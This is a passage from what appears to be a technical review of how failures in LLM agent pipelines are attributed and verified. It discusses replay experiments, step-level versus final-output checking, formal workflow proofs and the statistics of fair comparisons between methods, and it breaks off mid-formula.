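In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested the inference directly with single agents in a simulated retailer's back office. The agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records, with each action counted as one step.

In the diagnosis test, a model read a complete failed run and chose one action to replace. The system restored the state before that action, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue from there five times. The score is the success rate of these continuations minus the success rate when the agent's original action was repeated from the same point. This subtraction accounts for runs that succeed on a second try without any diagnosis.

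In the live test, a model monitored the run without being told whether it would fail, and could replace one action before any irreversible step, such as a refund or an email. The researchers mixed 25 successful runs with the 62 failures. They ran both tests on four models.

| Model | Improvement after diagnosis, in points | Improvement from live supervision, in points | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in successful runs |
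|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly worse during the run than when it was given the complete record and told that the run had failed. During the run, it tended to intervene early, usually by making the agent read another document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. For the other three models, the extra information made no detectable difference. The models also intervened in nearly every failing run and in few successful ones, but many of these interventions didn't rescue the run. Noticing trouble was therefore much easier than correcting it with one action. These results support the objection that poor attribution doesn't rule out useful live checks.

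The test favoured live supervision in some respects. The researchers selected failures that small agents made repeatedly, and the supervisors saw everything the agent had seen. Most of the successful runs also came from a stronger agent that produced none of the failures, so a supervisor might have recognised the agent instead of the error. A supervisor doing that should have raised more false alarms when the weaker agents succeeded, but it raised fewer.

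Simpler detectors had less success on another task. Zhao and colleagues tried to predict failure in tau-bench's customer-service tasks from features such as a run's length and the dependencies between its steps. Every detector had less than a 70% chance of ranking a failed run as riskier than a successful one, whether it used a quarter of the run or all of it. Using the whole run may not have helped much because these features leave out the part of the record that contains the evidence.

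### Whether better attribution raises task success

None of the multi-agent studies described here shows that higher attribution accuracy leads to more completed tasks. Zhang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues compare their answers with labels. Liao and colleagues ask a model whether a correction would have worked, without rerunning the system. Chen and colleagues rerun only a few steps because they found that many failures come from flaws in the system's design, which correcting a single step may not overcome. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) also found that replay could recover only 39 of 257 failures on tau-bench. The replay made no new model calls, so it may have missed runs that an agent could have rescued by responding to the correction.

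*ReplayRCA* offers the closest evidence, though it tested single agents. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to replace the last action of each run, its improvement fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points, so choosing the right place to intervene matters. Replacements also improved results more when a model chose the step that most other models chose (48.1 points against 30.5), although models may have agreed more often on easier cases.

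Finding the agreed step still didn't guarantee that a model could repair the run, and agreement and repair were only moderately correlated. GPT-6 Astra chose the agreed step most often, in 87% of cases, but ranked eighth of 13 models for repairing runs. Its exact rank means little, because none of the differences between the models was statistically reliable.

For example, an agent handling a late-delivery claim sent the customer an inadequate email at step 43. Nine models replaced the email, and after each replacement the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Two other models made it look up an order at step 34, which led to success in three of five. Counting only step 43 as correct would have marked this useful repair as wrong. Another model changed a refund at step 42, one step before the email, and the agent failed all five times, though it succeeded three times when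 it repeated its original action at that step.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim about the cause of a failure should rest on such reruns, because a transcript doesn't show whether an event caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They cite methods such as DoVer, which edits an agent's plan or message and resumes the run. But reruns can mislead if the saved state is incomplete. In one of their tests, the saved state omitted the position of the random-number generator. Restored copies of a run matched one another but differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. Saving the position removed the differences. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem by using a deterministic environment and checking that each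 rerun reproduced every earlier observation exactly.

Attribution may be more useful for deciding where to put a check than for repairing individual runs. On the Magentic-One logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures, even though they rarely found the exact step. A developer could add a verifier after that agent, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether this would raise the success rate.

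## Which errors checks catch and which they miss

A developer who knows which agent fails most often can decide where to put a verifier, but still has to work out what it should test. Checking only the final answer misses errors that don't change it, and checking a single step misses errors that arise only when steps are combined. Even a well-placed verifier can miss an error if it has the same weaknesses as the agent or tests too little.

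### Right answers reached the wrong way

A right answer can rest on faulty reasoning, as the early experiments on grade-school mathematics showed. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when single models solve competition mathematics. Graduate students with competition experience graded every step of solutions from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

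| Source of the problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The graders found faults in 88 of the 146 solutions. Only 29 of those had a wrong final answer, so comparing final answers with the key would have caught only about a third of the flawed solutions.

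The grading was strict, so a solution counted as flawed if its general rule was a guess based on a pattern in a few examples. Such a guess may not bother someone who needs only the final number, but it matters if another agent reuses the argument. Guo and colleagues blame the flaws on training that rewards only final answers, though they had no model trained another way for comparison.

Language models also had trouble finding these flaws. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 75.9% as an ordinary judge and 83.4% when it checked each step separately. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of flawed solutions caught with the share of flags that are correct. On the 146 problems in the table, a verifier that flagged every solution would score 75.2%, only 0.7 points below the ordinary judge.

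Agents that take actions can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight single agents that shopped for a simulated customer, with 160 trials each. One agent, GPT-OSS 20B, made 15.3% of its additions to the cart before the customer had confirmed them. If the customer wanted the product anyway, checking only the final cart misses the error. The simulated customer also sometimes helped after a failed search by giving the product's exact name, so a correct cart doesn't prove that the agent could find the product on its own.

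### Steps that pass alone and fail together

Checks on individual steps have the opposite weakness. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, describe a single agent that had to name the son of a certain Italian navigator. The navigator had explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent split the question into four subtasks:

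1. Find the region where Esparza was born. The agent correctly found Guadalajara, Mexico.
2. Find the navigator father of a person whose name is associated with that region. It returned Giovanni Battista Caviglia, which is wrong.
3. Find who explored the east coast of "the region" from subtask 2, although that result was a person. It returned James Cook.
4. Find the navigator whose name is the result of subtask 3. It found no answer before its budget ran out.

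A program checked that each result was non-empty, had the expected type, came without a tool error and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. Every result the agent returned passed. A rule comparing the second and third subtasks would have detected that the second produces a person while the third needs a region, and could have stopped the run without calling a model. The system would then have had to rewrite the plan, because repeating the third subtask couldn't fix the mismatch. Afoud and Wu propose this kind of check but have not yet built it.

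Omitted requirements are even harder to catch, because a skipped step has no output to check. Suppose the user asks for the district's density and how it has changed since the last census, and the planner leaves out the second part. The searcher, calculator and writer can all follow the plan perfectly, and only comparing the plan or the final answer with the user's question would reveal the omission.

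*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how common such failures are. The study examined 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. These fall into three groups: misalignment between agents, failures of verification, and problems in the system's design, such as ignoring the task's requirements. Agreement among the human annotators was 0.88, compared with 0.64 among Chen and colleagues' annotators on which step was at fault. People apparently find it easier to agree on the type of a failure than on the step that caused it.

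Verification failures include stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, and checking incorrectly. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts these at 6.2%, 8.2% and 9.1% of failures, or 23.5% together. It presents the numbers as results from its own agents, but they may come from Cemri and colleagues, because both works report the same rate (11.8%) for ignoring the task's requirements. Better checks could prevent more or less than 23.5% of failures, because a good verifier could also catch some design and coordination errors, but some of the errors it caught would be impossible to repair.

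*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that adding a check against the high-level objective improved results by 15.6% in one experiment. This kind of check can find an omitted requirement. The figure doesn't separate the effect of the check from the effect of any extra work it triggered.

Hand-offs can fail in similar ways even when every message has the right form. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a sequential pipeline gave a confident probability although no later stage had checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that can't see one another's private information. Its list of verification failures includes relying on unchecked corroboration and detecting a problem without acting on it. A better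 verifier wouldn't help with the second of these failures, because the system doesn't act on the verifier's findings.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system, because components that all work as designed can still interact badly. A final check is therefore still useful even in a pipeline that checks every step.

### Errors that the agent and verifier share

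Checking adds little if the verifier misunderstands the task in the same way as the agent. Afoud and Wu used the same 8-billion-parameter model as agent and judge, and think this is why their judges contributed so little. The judge of plans rejected all five plans it was given, repeatedly objecting that the plan didn't guarantee that two things were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so rewriting the plan couldn't resolve the objection. Afoud and Wu suggest using a stronger model as the judge, or limiting the judge to questions for which a program can supply the evidence, such as whether a particular passage supports the answer.

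Using several verifiers helps only if they miss different errors. In the earlier calculation, four critics that each caught 60% of errors caught 97% together, assuming that each missed errors independently of the others. But if no critic can detect 30% of the errors, the system can't catch more than 70%, however many critics it has. Each critic's catch rate is 60% in both cases, so a developer also has to count the errors that every critic misses.

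Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, try to make the verifiers differ by varying the model, the aspect each verifier examines and how it reaches a verdict, such as answering immediately or working through the solution. Each verifier performs an outcome check, approving or rejecting a finished output, and the system keeps the output with the most approvals.

In one example, five different verifiers examined an incorrect mathematics solution from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and three found the mistake. One of the other two approved the solution because it answered without reasoning through the steps. The other checked only unit conversions, and approved it because the problem contained no units. Repeating the unit check would only have added approvals, since the mistake was outside its scope. Repeating a check can't correct its systematic mistakes, including the agreement bias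 discussed earlier.

Lifshitz and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks, choosing among 16 outputs each time. Their verifiers ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. The table gives the gain over a majority vote, in percentage points, for four of the models that wrote the outputs.

| Model that wrote the outputs | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
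| Mistral 7B | +4.0 | +11.0 | +4.0 | +13.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +7.0 | +3.4 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +2.4 | +0.6 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

The verifiers beat the majority vote in 25 of the 32 combinations, tied in one and lost in six. The test sets had 300 questions for the first two benchmarks and 100 for the others, so many of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance. The method also made verifier calls for all 16 outputs, which the majority vote didn't need.

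The gains were largest for Mistral 7B, a weak model, and absent for GPT-4o, so some of the benefit probably came from verifiers with more knowledge than the model they were checking. But Gemini 1.5 Pro gained from weaker verifiers on all four benchmarks. This would be expected if the verifiers made different errors than Gemini did, but the accuracy scores don't directly measure how much their errors overlapped.

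### Checks that run but test too little

A passing check is only as informative as the test behind it. Luo and colleagues measured how informative a passing check was when agents tested their own work. Ten single agents each attempted 89 terminal tasks three times, and they almost always checked their first solutions without being told to. The researchers then restored 2,498 first solutions in fresh environments and ran the official test on them.

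When a self-check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. A pass was much weaker evidence that a solution was correct, because 48.5% of the solutions that passed were wrong. The table shows the results for six of the agents and the average for all ten.

| Agent | First solutions that were correct | Wrong solutions exposed by a self-check | Passed solutions that were correct |
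|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% |

Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest agent, had one of the highest catch rates, but solutions that passed its checks were the least likely to be right. Out of 1,000 of its first solutions, about 880 would be wrong and 120 right. Its checks would pass about 266 of the wrong ones and 111 of the right ones, so fewer than a third of the solutions that passed would be right. GPT-5.5 caught a smaller share of its own errors, perhaps because a strong agent makes fewer obvious mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to test for.

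These figures depend on what counts as a pass. The study accepted any successful check, even one that only confirmed that a required file existed, as long as no other check exposed an error. It also counted an error as exposed if the output showed it, even if the agent overlooked it. Three language models made these classifications. Each model was fully right only 77% to 87% of the time on 20 runs with labels that people had corrected.

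A pass on the first solution also isn't the agent's last word. Agents often kept working, and 57.3% of their final solutions were correct.

Models can be taught to check their work better, at least in part. Luo and colleagues had a small model write a first solution, then had GLM-5.2 take over to test and repair it. They trained the small model only on GLM-5.2's part of the run. Across three models, this raised success on the terminal tasks by 9.7 to 16.9 points, compared with 1.1 to 8.6 points for training on GLM-5.2's complete runs. Somewhat more than half of the average gain came after the first solution, and the rest came from better first solutions, so verification doesn't account for the whole gain.

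An agent can also miss errors by checking the wrong part of its work. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a budget workbook that must contain correct totals and after-tax revenue. The first checks looked only at labels and headers, so a workbook with wrong totals could have passed. An improved check read the expense and revenue cells and recalculated the results. Producing more workbooks would not have helped while the checks covered only labels and headers.

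In one method, an evaluator inspects the agent's results with tools, and the system revises both the agent's procedures and the evaluator's checks as it works on a task. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fills every role. On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks, success was 37.0% with the full method, 35.4% when the evaluator's checks stayed fixed and 34.3% without active inspection. On 97 banking tasks, removing active inspection lowered success from 49.5% to 46.0%. Each figure averages three runs with a spread of one to three points, so the effects are probably real but small. Examining better evidence apparently helps even when the agent and verifier share a model. However, a comparison method that used the benchmark's own scores as feedback reached 42.6% on AutomationBench, so inspection doesn't replace knowing the right answer.

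### What programs and rules can settle

A program that tests a condition gives the same result every time and is unaffected by how fluent an answer is. It is especially good at catching malformed output, which can account for a large share of errors. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the errors of AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, running on a 14-billion-parameter model. Format errors made up 52.9% of the errors on MMLU-Pro, 57.4% on MATH and about 22% on GPQA. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, so the shares are likely to be lower elsewhere.

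Errors in well-formed output are harder for a program to catch. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that multi-agent runs often finish with a wrong result but no hard error signal. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, tended to return complete answers with the wrong facts or names.

The *VReAct* pilot tried to measure what rules and judges each contribute. It made 47 runs on five questions, each requiring four linked searches, with Llama 3.1 8B in every role. The plain agent answered none correctly and ran until it reached a limit. With rules that checked its answers, but no planner or judge, it answered four of the five correctly. The reported score is eight out of ten because it counts a second pass that reproduced the first.

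Nine times in the logged runs, the agent replaced a rejected answer with a different one that the system accepted. Rules produced eight of these corrections. But the versions with rules also had a safeguard against repeating the same tool call, which might on its own have prevented the endless searching. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

In the remaining correction, the agent submitted placeholder text instead of an answer. All seven rules for answers accepted it, but a judge caught it, and Afoud and Wu could then write the same check in three lines of code. They recommend running a judge during development, turning the errors it repeatedly catches into rules, and keeping the live judge for questions of meaning.

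How much a program can check also depends on what the system records. The shopping study reconstructed the cart by replaying the successful tool calls in order, then compared which questions the evaluator could answer with different amounts of evidence. In the table, "rule" means a program is enough, "model" means a language model must judge, and "mixed" means the check needs both.

| Question | Final cart | Transcript | Transcript and store records | Full simulator record |
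|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cart match what the customer wanted? | Rule | Guess | Rule | Rule |
| Did the agent do what it claimed to have done? | No | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Is a stated price correct? | No | Guess | Mixed | Mixed |
| Is a product description accurate? | No | Guess | Model | Model |
| Did a search find what the customer had already requested? | No | Guess | Guess | Rule |

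Answering the last question requires the full record, because a search shouldn't count as a failure for missing a product the customer hadn't yet mentioned. The simulator set in advance when each product would come up.

The extra evidence revealed different kinds of error. When the agent ran on Qwen3 30B, 15.8% of its claims to have taken an action had no matching tool call. A program can check for this once a model has extracted the claim. Only 2.9% of the agent's numbers were wrong, but 25.2% of its claims about product features lacked support. A rule that checked prices would have missed the unsupported feature claims, and the judge that found them had not been calibrated against human labels.

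Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde could check exactly whether the cart was right because they chose the target products before each conversation. Their method can't handle customers who change their minds or would accept any of several products. A live shop also has a record of the cart, but no hidden target to compare it with.

### What a proof leaves unproved

Formal proof can check a whole workflow before any agent runs. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes each step by its preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and its postconditions, which should hold when it finishes. The proof assistant Lean then checks that earlier steps supply everything each later step needs.

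Checking preconditions can reveal that a step hasn't received the information it needs. Suppose the district pipeline includes the fact-checker again, but the searcher passes on only the number. The fact-checker's precondition fails because no earlier step has given it the source. Wang and colleagues found a similar fault in a coding workflow, where the step that verified a repair had no access to its details.

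Some faults involve the workflow as a whole, so rules about individual variables can miss them. In one design for multiple-choice questions, the agent judged the options one after another and could see its earlier judgments, which could influence the later ones. Of 40 workflows generated for these questions, 21 failed the full check. The rules about individual variables alone caught eight of these and missed the other 13.

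Workflows that passed also performed better when five models ran them. On 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, they solved 58.3%, compared with 43.5% for those that failed. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. But each comparison used only three workflows that passed and three that failed. If passing were unrelated to quality, the three best workflows would still all pass one time in 20. The passing workflows also tended to have better retry loops, which could improve results by themselves.

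The proof assumes that a language model can carry out each step as specified when the step's preconditions hold, so it can't rule out that the searcher returns a population from an old census when it should return the current one. To find such errors, the system must also check the actual run. Lean checks properties with precise definitions, other programs check matters such as whether a web address works, and a language model, which can make mistakes, checks the rest, including many questions of meaning.

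The specification can also be wrong. A language model translated the workflows' instructions into formal conditions, and a manual review of 1,460 of these conditions found 36 errors, 34 of which made a condition too permissive. Correcting them changed none of the verdicts. This is good evidence that the translation matched the instructions, but the instructions themselves may omit something the user needs. If the district pipeline's specification requires only "a population figure" and not the current one, then 84,000 satisfies it, and a proof that the searcher met its specification would be valid.

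## How to test whether step checking helps

The claim to test is that checking intermediate steps gives better results than checking the finished output, using the same amount of computation. Comparing a pipeline with and without a step verifier can't establish this, because the verifier also adds attempts, computation and often a second model.

*MASPRM* shows why step checking should be compared with a method that uses the same number of agent calls, as well as with a single run. On GSM8K, a single run of its four-agent pipeline was right 47.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 63.4% when a 1.5-billion-parameter process scorer chose the best of five messages at every step. A majority vote over five full runs, which also takes 20 agent calls but uses no scorer, reached the same 63.4%.

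### Six arms

An arm is one of the methods that an experiment compares. All arms should use the same agents, prompts and questions, and those competing for the best result should also use the same amount of compute.

| Arm | What the system does | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | Runs the pipeline once, unchecked | The pipeline was already this good |
| Majority vote | Makes several full runs and takes the most common answer | Extra runs explain the gain |
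| Same verifier on full runs | Makes several full runs and keeps the one the verifier prefers | The verifier would help just as much at the end |
| Random choice of steps | Produces several candidates at each step and keeps one at random | The way of producing candidates explains the gain |
| Second attempt | Repeats the work without a check and keeps the new version | Having another try explains the gain |
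| Step checking | Lets the verifier choose among candidates, or order repairs, at each step | |

The most important comparison is with the same verifier applied to full runs, because only the timing of the check changes. In *MASPRM*, the 7-billion-parameter scorer did 1.1 to 5.6 points better when it chose messages during the run than when it weighted the votes of full runs, with equal agent calls. For the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, choosing messages ranged from 2.3 points worse to 0.4 points better. Checking during the run consistently helped only with the larger scorer, although averaging the step scores may have made the vote less accurate.

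A majority vote works only when answers can match exactly. Several runs can agree on a population density, but two correct software repairs rarely contain the same code. For open-ended work, the main baseline for step checking therefore has to be the verifier applied to full runs.

Choosing at random among candidates should give the same results, on average, as a single run. If it doesn't, something else in the procedure has changed the agents' work, such as a filter that discards malformed candidates. This random-choice control could also have shown whether the prompt or the verifier's choices caused the drop that Zou and colleagues saw when their coding agent knew about the verifier. For selective checking, the control should randomly pick which steps to check.

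The second-attempt arm matters most for systems that repair work. A fresh attempt is no better than the first on average, but it can succeed if the original problem was temporary. Tao and Yin (2026) included this arm in *When Tools Silently Lie* and found that the second attempt accounted for the whole gain (see the next part).

Pass@k is also worth calculating from the full runs, since it needs no further computation. In the study by Zou and colleagues, at least one of three unchecked MiniMax runs solved 82.2% of the tasks, compared with 75.5% for an average run. A perfect selector would therefore have gained 6.7 points, but the agent's own model gained only 0.4 when it chose among three runs. The verifier was the weak point, since the runs contained enough correct solutions for a larger gain.

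The next table shows which arms the main studies include.

| Study | Single run | Majority vote | Same verifier on full runs | Random choice | Second attempt | Step checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkataramani and colleagues | Yes | No | Nearly, for AFlow | No | No | Yes |
| *MASPRM* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Zou and colleagues | Yes | No | Same model, different scoring | No | No | Yes |
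| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Nearly | Self-checks only |
| Tao and Yin | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

None of the studies includes all six. Only those in the first two rows tested multi-agent systems, while the others attached checks to single agents. The entry for Zhang and colleagues says "nearly" because their automatic rejections made every agent continue working without giving it any information about its work.

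### A second attempt or an instruction to check

Tao and Yin gave a single agent questions about small data tables and secretly altered what its tools returned. For example, if the agent asked which store had the highest revenue, the tool might return the right amount, $450,000, but name the wrong store. The table itself was unchanged, so the agent could find the correct store by reading the rows. In the main experiment, they altered only the first suitable result, and later calls returned correct data.

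The experiment compared four methods on 118 questions, using Claude Haiku 4.5:

- The agent answers once.
- The agent answers twice without seeing its first answer, and the system keeps the second answer.
- The agent answers, then receives that answer as an untrusted claim with an instruction to check it against the data. The system keeps the checked answer.
- The agent does the same, but both attempts also include a checklist covering matters such as units, filters and labels.

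The experiment checks finished answers rather than steps, so it can't show whether step checking helps. It is still useful because it separates the effect of the instruction to check from the effect of the second attempt that comes with it. The accuracy figures for working tools are calculated from the published results for the two question types.

| Method | Correct, tools working | Correct, one false result | Average time, one false result |
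|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 99% | 89% | 16.9 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | 99% | 100% | 35.9 seconds |
| Instruction to check | 92% | 90% | 33.6 seconds |
| Instruction and checklist | 98% | 97% | 39.8 seconds |

The plain second attempt, which included no instruction to check anything, gained 11 points (95% interval about 6 to 17). If Tao and Yin had compared only the first and last methods, they would have attributed a gain of more than eight points to checking.

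The second attempt did so well because the false result appeared only once. In a smaller experiment on three public tables, Tao and Yin controlled what the agent saw the second time. With correct data, plain retries succeeded in all 48 cases and reviews of the first attempt in 47 of 48. When the data remained false, both methods failed every time. Success depended on the evidence available to the agent, whether or not it was told to check.

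Another test allowed false results to recur. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent gave the false answer even after making a relevant check. In 78 of those runs, every relevant check also returned false data. The same would happen in the district example if each new search returned the old census page. Simply trying again would not help then, but a verifier that looked at the census year might still catch the error.

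In the table, an instruction to check scores lower than simply trying again, probably because of scoring errors. Two people independently scored 200 runs and agreed on every one. The automatic scorer had marked eight correct answers as wrong, six of them in the arm with the instruction to check. On the 20 questions in this sample with a false result, the scorer gave that arm 80%, while the people gave it 100%, the same as the plain second attempt. An earlier version of the scorer and answer key had also given both methods 93% on the full set of runs.

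An automatic scorer can misread an answer that an agent has checked, because the agent tends to write about it differently, perhaps mentioning both the old value and the new one. People who don't know which arm produced each answer should score a sample from every arm. An overall accuracy figure for the scorer isn't enough. This scorer agreed with people 96% of the time, but most of its errors were on answers from one method.

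### How many questions an experiment needs

If a system answers 70% of questions correctly, its score on a set of 30 has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30), or 8.4 percentage points. About a third of the time, the score will differ from 70% by more than that.

Running the same 30 questions again removes only part of this uncertainty. Suppose two-thirds of all possible questions are easy, and the system gets them right 95% of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets them right 20% of the time. The average is still 70%. With three runs per question, the standard error falls to 7.1 points. Even with unlimited runs, it can't fall below 6.5 points, because a set of 30 may contain more easy questions than usual.

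Published spreads often leave out the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited sample of questions. Venkataramani and colleagues report the spread between three runs on the same questions. ADAS with a judge at the agent level scored 58.33% on AIME 2025 with a spread of 0.00, because it solved 14 of 24 questions in every run. As an estimate of how the system would do on similar questions, that score has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

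Comparing two methods takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions needed is roughly

different questions in each arm: n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

same questions in both arms: n = 7.85 × (q − d²) / d²

where p is the accuracy, d is the gain and q is the share of questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. The table uses p = 70% and q = 20%.

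| Gain to detect | Questions per arm, different questions | Questions, same in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 620 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 3,900 |

If step checking scored five percentage points higher than the other method on the same 620 questions, it would be right where the other was wrong on about 78 questions, and wrong where the other was right on about 47. Only these 125 questions provide evidence about which method is better, so even a large question set is no use for the comparison if both methods solve or both fail every question in it.

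With one run per arm on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the same rate of disagreement, an experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 5.6 points or more. Zou and colleagues found gains of 1.7 points for each of two coding agents. They ran each method three times, which helps detect smaller gains, but judging from the published spreads, neither gain is statistically significant at the 5% level by itself. A paired analysis of individual tasks would be more sensitive.

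The analysis also has to account for questions that aren't independent. The 118 questions in Tao and Yin's experiment come from 87 templates and 30 data files, and an agent that misreads one file may fail on every question about it. Tao and Yin account for this by resampling whole groups of related questions when they calculate confidence intervals. Steps from the same run are also related, so 5,000 steps from 100 runs don't provide 5,000 independent tests of whether checking improves the final answer.

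### The best of several settings

A researcher who tries several settings and reports only the highest score will usually overstate that setting's accuracy. For example, if six settings are equally accurate and their scores vary independently with a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.8 points too high on average.

Venkataramani and colleagues report a "best configuration" for each system, chosen from six combinations of judge and context (five for Debate). On AIME 2024, the six scores for AFlow average 78.5%, and the best is 81.9%. On AIME 2025, the scores for DyLAN average 75.9%, and the best is 80.0%. The best scores exceed the averages by 3.5 and 4.1 points, which is about what chance alone would produce, since the spreads between runs imply standard errors of roughly 3 points.

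These are the two cases where the best configuration exceeded the pass@3 of the unchecked runs, so that comparison is doubtful. But the gain over a single unchecked run is not just a result of picking the best setting, because the average of all six settings is about 13 points above the unchecked score for AFlow and 10 points above it for DyLAN.

To avoid the problem, researchers can choose the setting on one group of questions and measure its accuracy on another. The same applies to thresholds, prompts and the choice of which steps to check. If a study reports results for many systems and benchmarks, it should also name its main comparison in advance, because some of the others will look impressive by luck.

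### Selected, faulty and leaked tasks

Researchers often choose tasks on which a check has room to help, which can make a useless check look effective. Suppose an agent solves each of 100 tasks half the time, and a pilot run fails on 50 of them. If the researchers keep only those 50 and use the pilot as the unchecked result, a useless check will appear to raise success from 0% to about 50%. Running the unchecked agent again on the chosen tasks and using the new result for comparison removes this bias.

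Zhang and colleagues used a pilot with four of their seven coding models to choose 31 Terminal-Bench tasks, aiming for a balance of easy, uncertain and hard ones. They also adjusted their selection from SWE-bench Verified after seeing how unchecked agents performed. The task selection doesn't seem to explain the benefit of a critic on Terminal-Bench. The average gain across the four critic designs was 8.2 points for the models in the pilot and 7.1 for the other three, a small difference given how much individual models varied.

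Even an unbiased gain on selected tasks will look larger than the gain on a whole benchmark. Zou and colleagues tuned their verifier on 202 tasks with especially variable outcomes. The simplest trained version gained 3.8 points on those tasks, but only 1.5 on all 500 tasks in the benchmark. That is almost exactly what we would expect if the verifier didn't change the score on the other 298.

The benchmark's tests may also be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark), had tests that reject correct solutions. If no solution could pass those 82 tasks, a check that added five points on the sound tasks would appear to add only 4.2 points overall. A faulty test can also reverse a result, for instance when a critic's feedback leads an agent to handle a case correctly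 but the test requires the wrong behaviour.

The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorised the published fix doesn't need a check, so leaked tasks can hide a real benefit. They can also exaggerate the benefit if the verifier recognises the published fix among the candidates, which it couldn't do with new work. The best protection is a separate set of recent, unpublished tasks, since removing tasks that look familiar would mean guessing what was in a model's training data.

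Small benchmarks written for one study need checking too. When Tao and Yin recalculated the answers to their 60 numerical questions, they found seven wrong values, two missing ties and two ambiguous questions. They corrected the answers and dropped the ambiguous questions for every method, without changing the recorded runs.

### Counting the full cost

A fair total of the resources a method uses includes everything the agents and the verifier read and write, as well as discarded candidates, repairs, and runs that fail or time out. Methods with the same limits can still use different amounts of resources. Tao and Yin gave their three two-attempt methods the same limits on steps and output, but the one with a checklist took 18% longer than the one with only an instruction to check.

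The cost of a small verifier is easy to leave out of the total. Zou and colleagues report a relative cost of 1.09 for their best method with MiniMax, but this excludes their verifier, which makes two calls for every action the agent proposes. If each of these calls cost a tenth as much as an agent call, including them would raise the relative cost to about 1.29.

Such a method, which uses 1.29 times the resources of a plain run, can be compared with choosing among full runs by using different methods on different tasks. Having the agent's own model choose among three full runs uses 3.5 times the resources of a plain run. Doing this for a random 12% of tasks, and making one plain run for the rest, would bring the average to about 1.29. Based on the published scores, this mixture would solve 75.5% of the tasks, compared with 77.2% for selective step checking. Step checking therefore keeps its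 advantage here even when the small verifier's resource use is counted. The bigger doubt is whether that advantage is due to chance.

A comparison at one budget can still mislead, because each method stops improving at a different point. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, analyse this limit for systems that retry until a verifier accepts. If an agent is right with probability p, and the verifier has catch rate c and false alarm rate f, the accuracy of accepted work is

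p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

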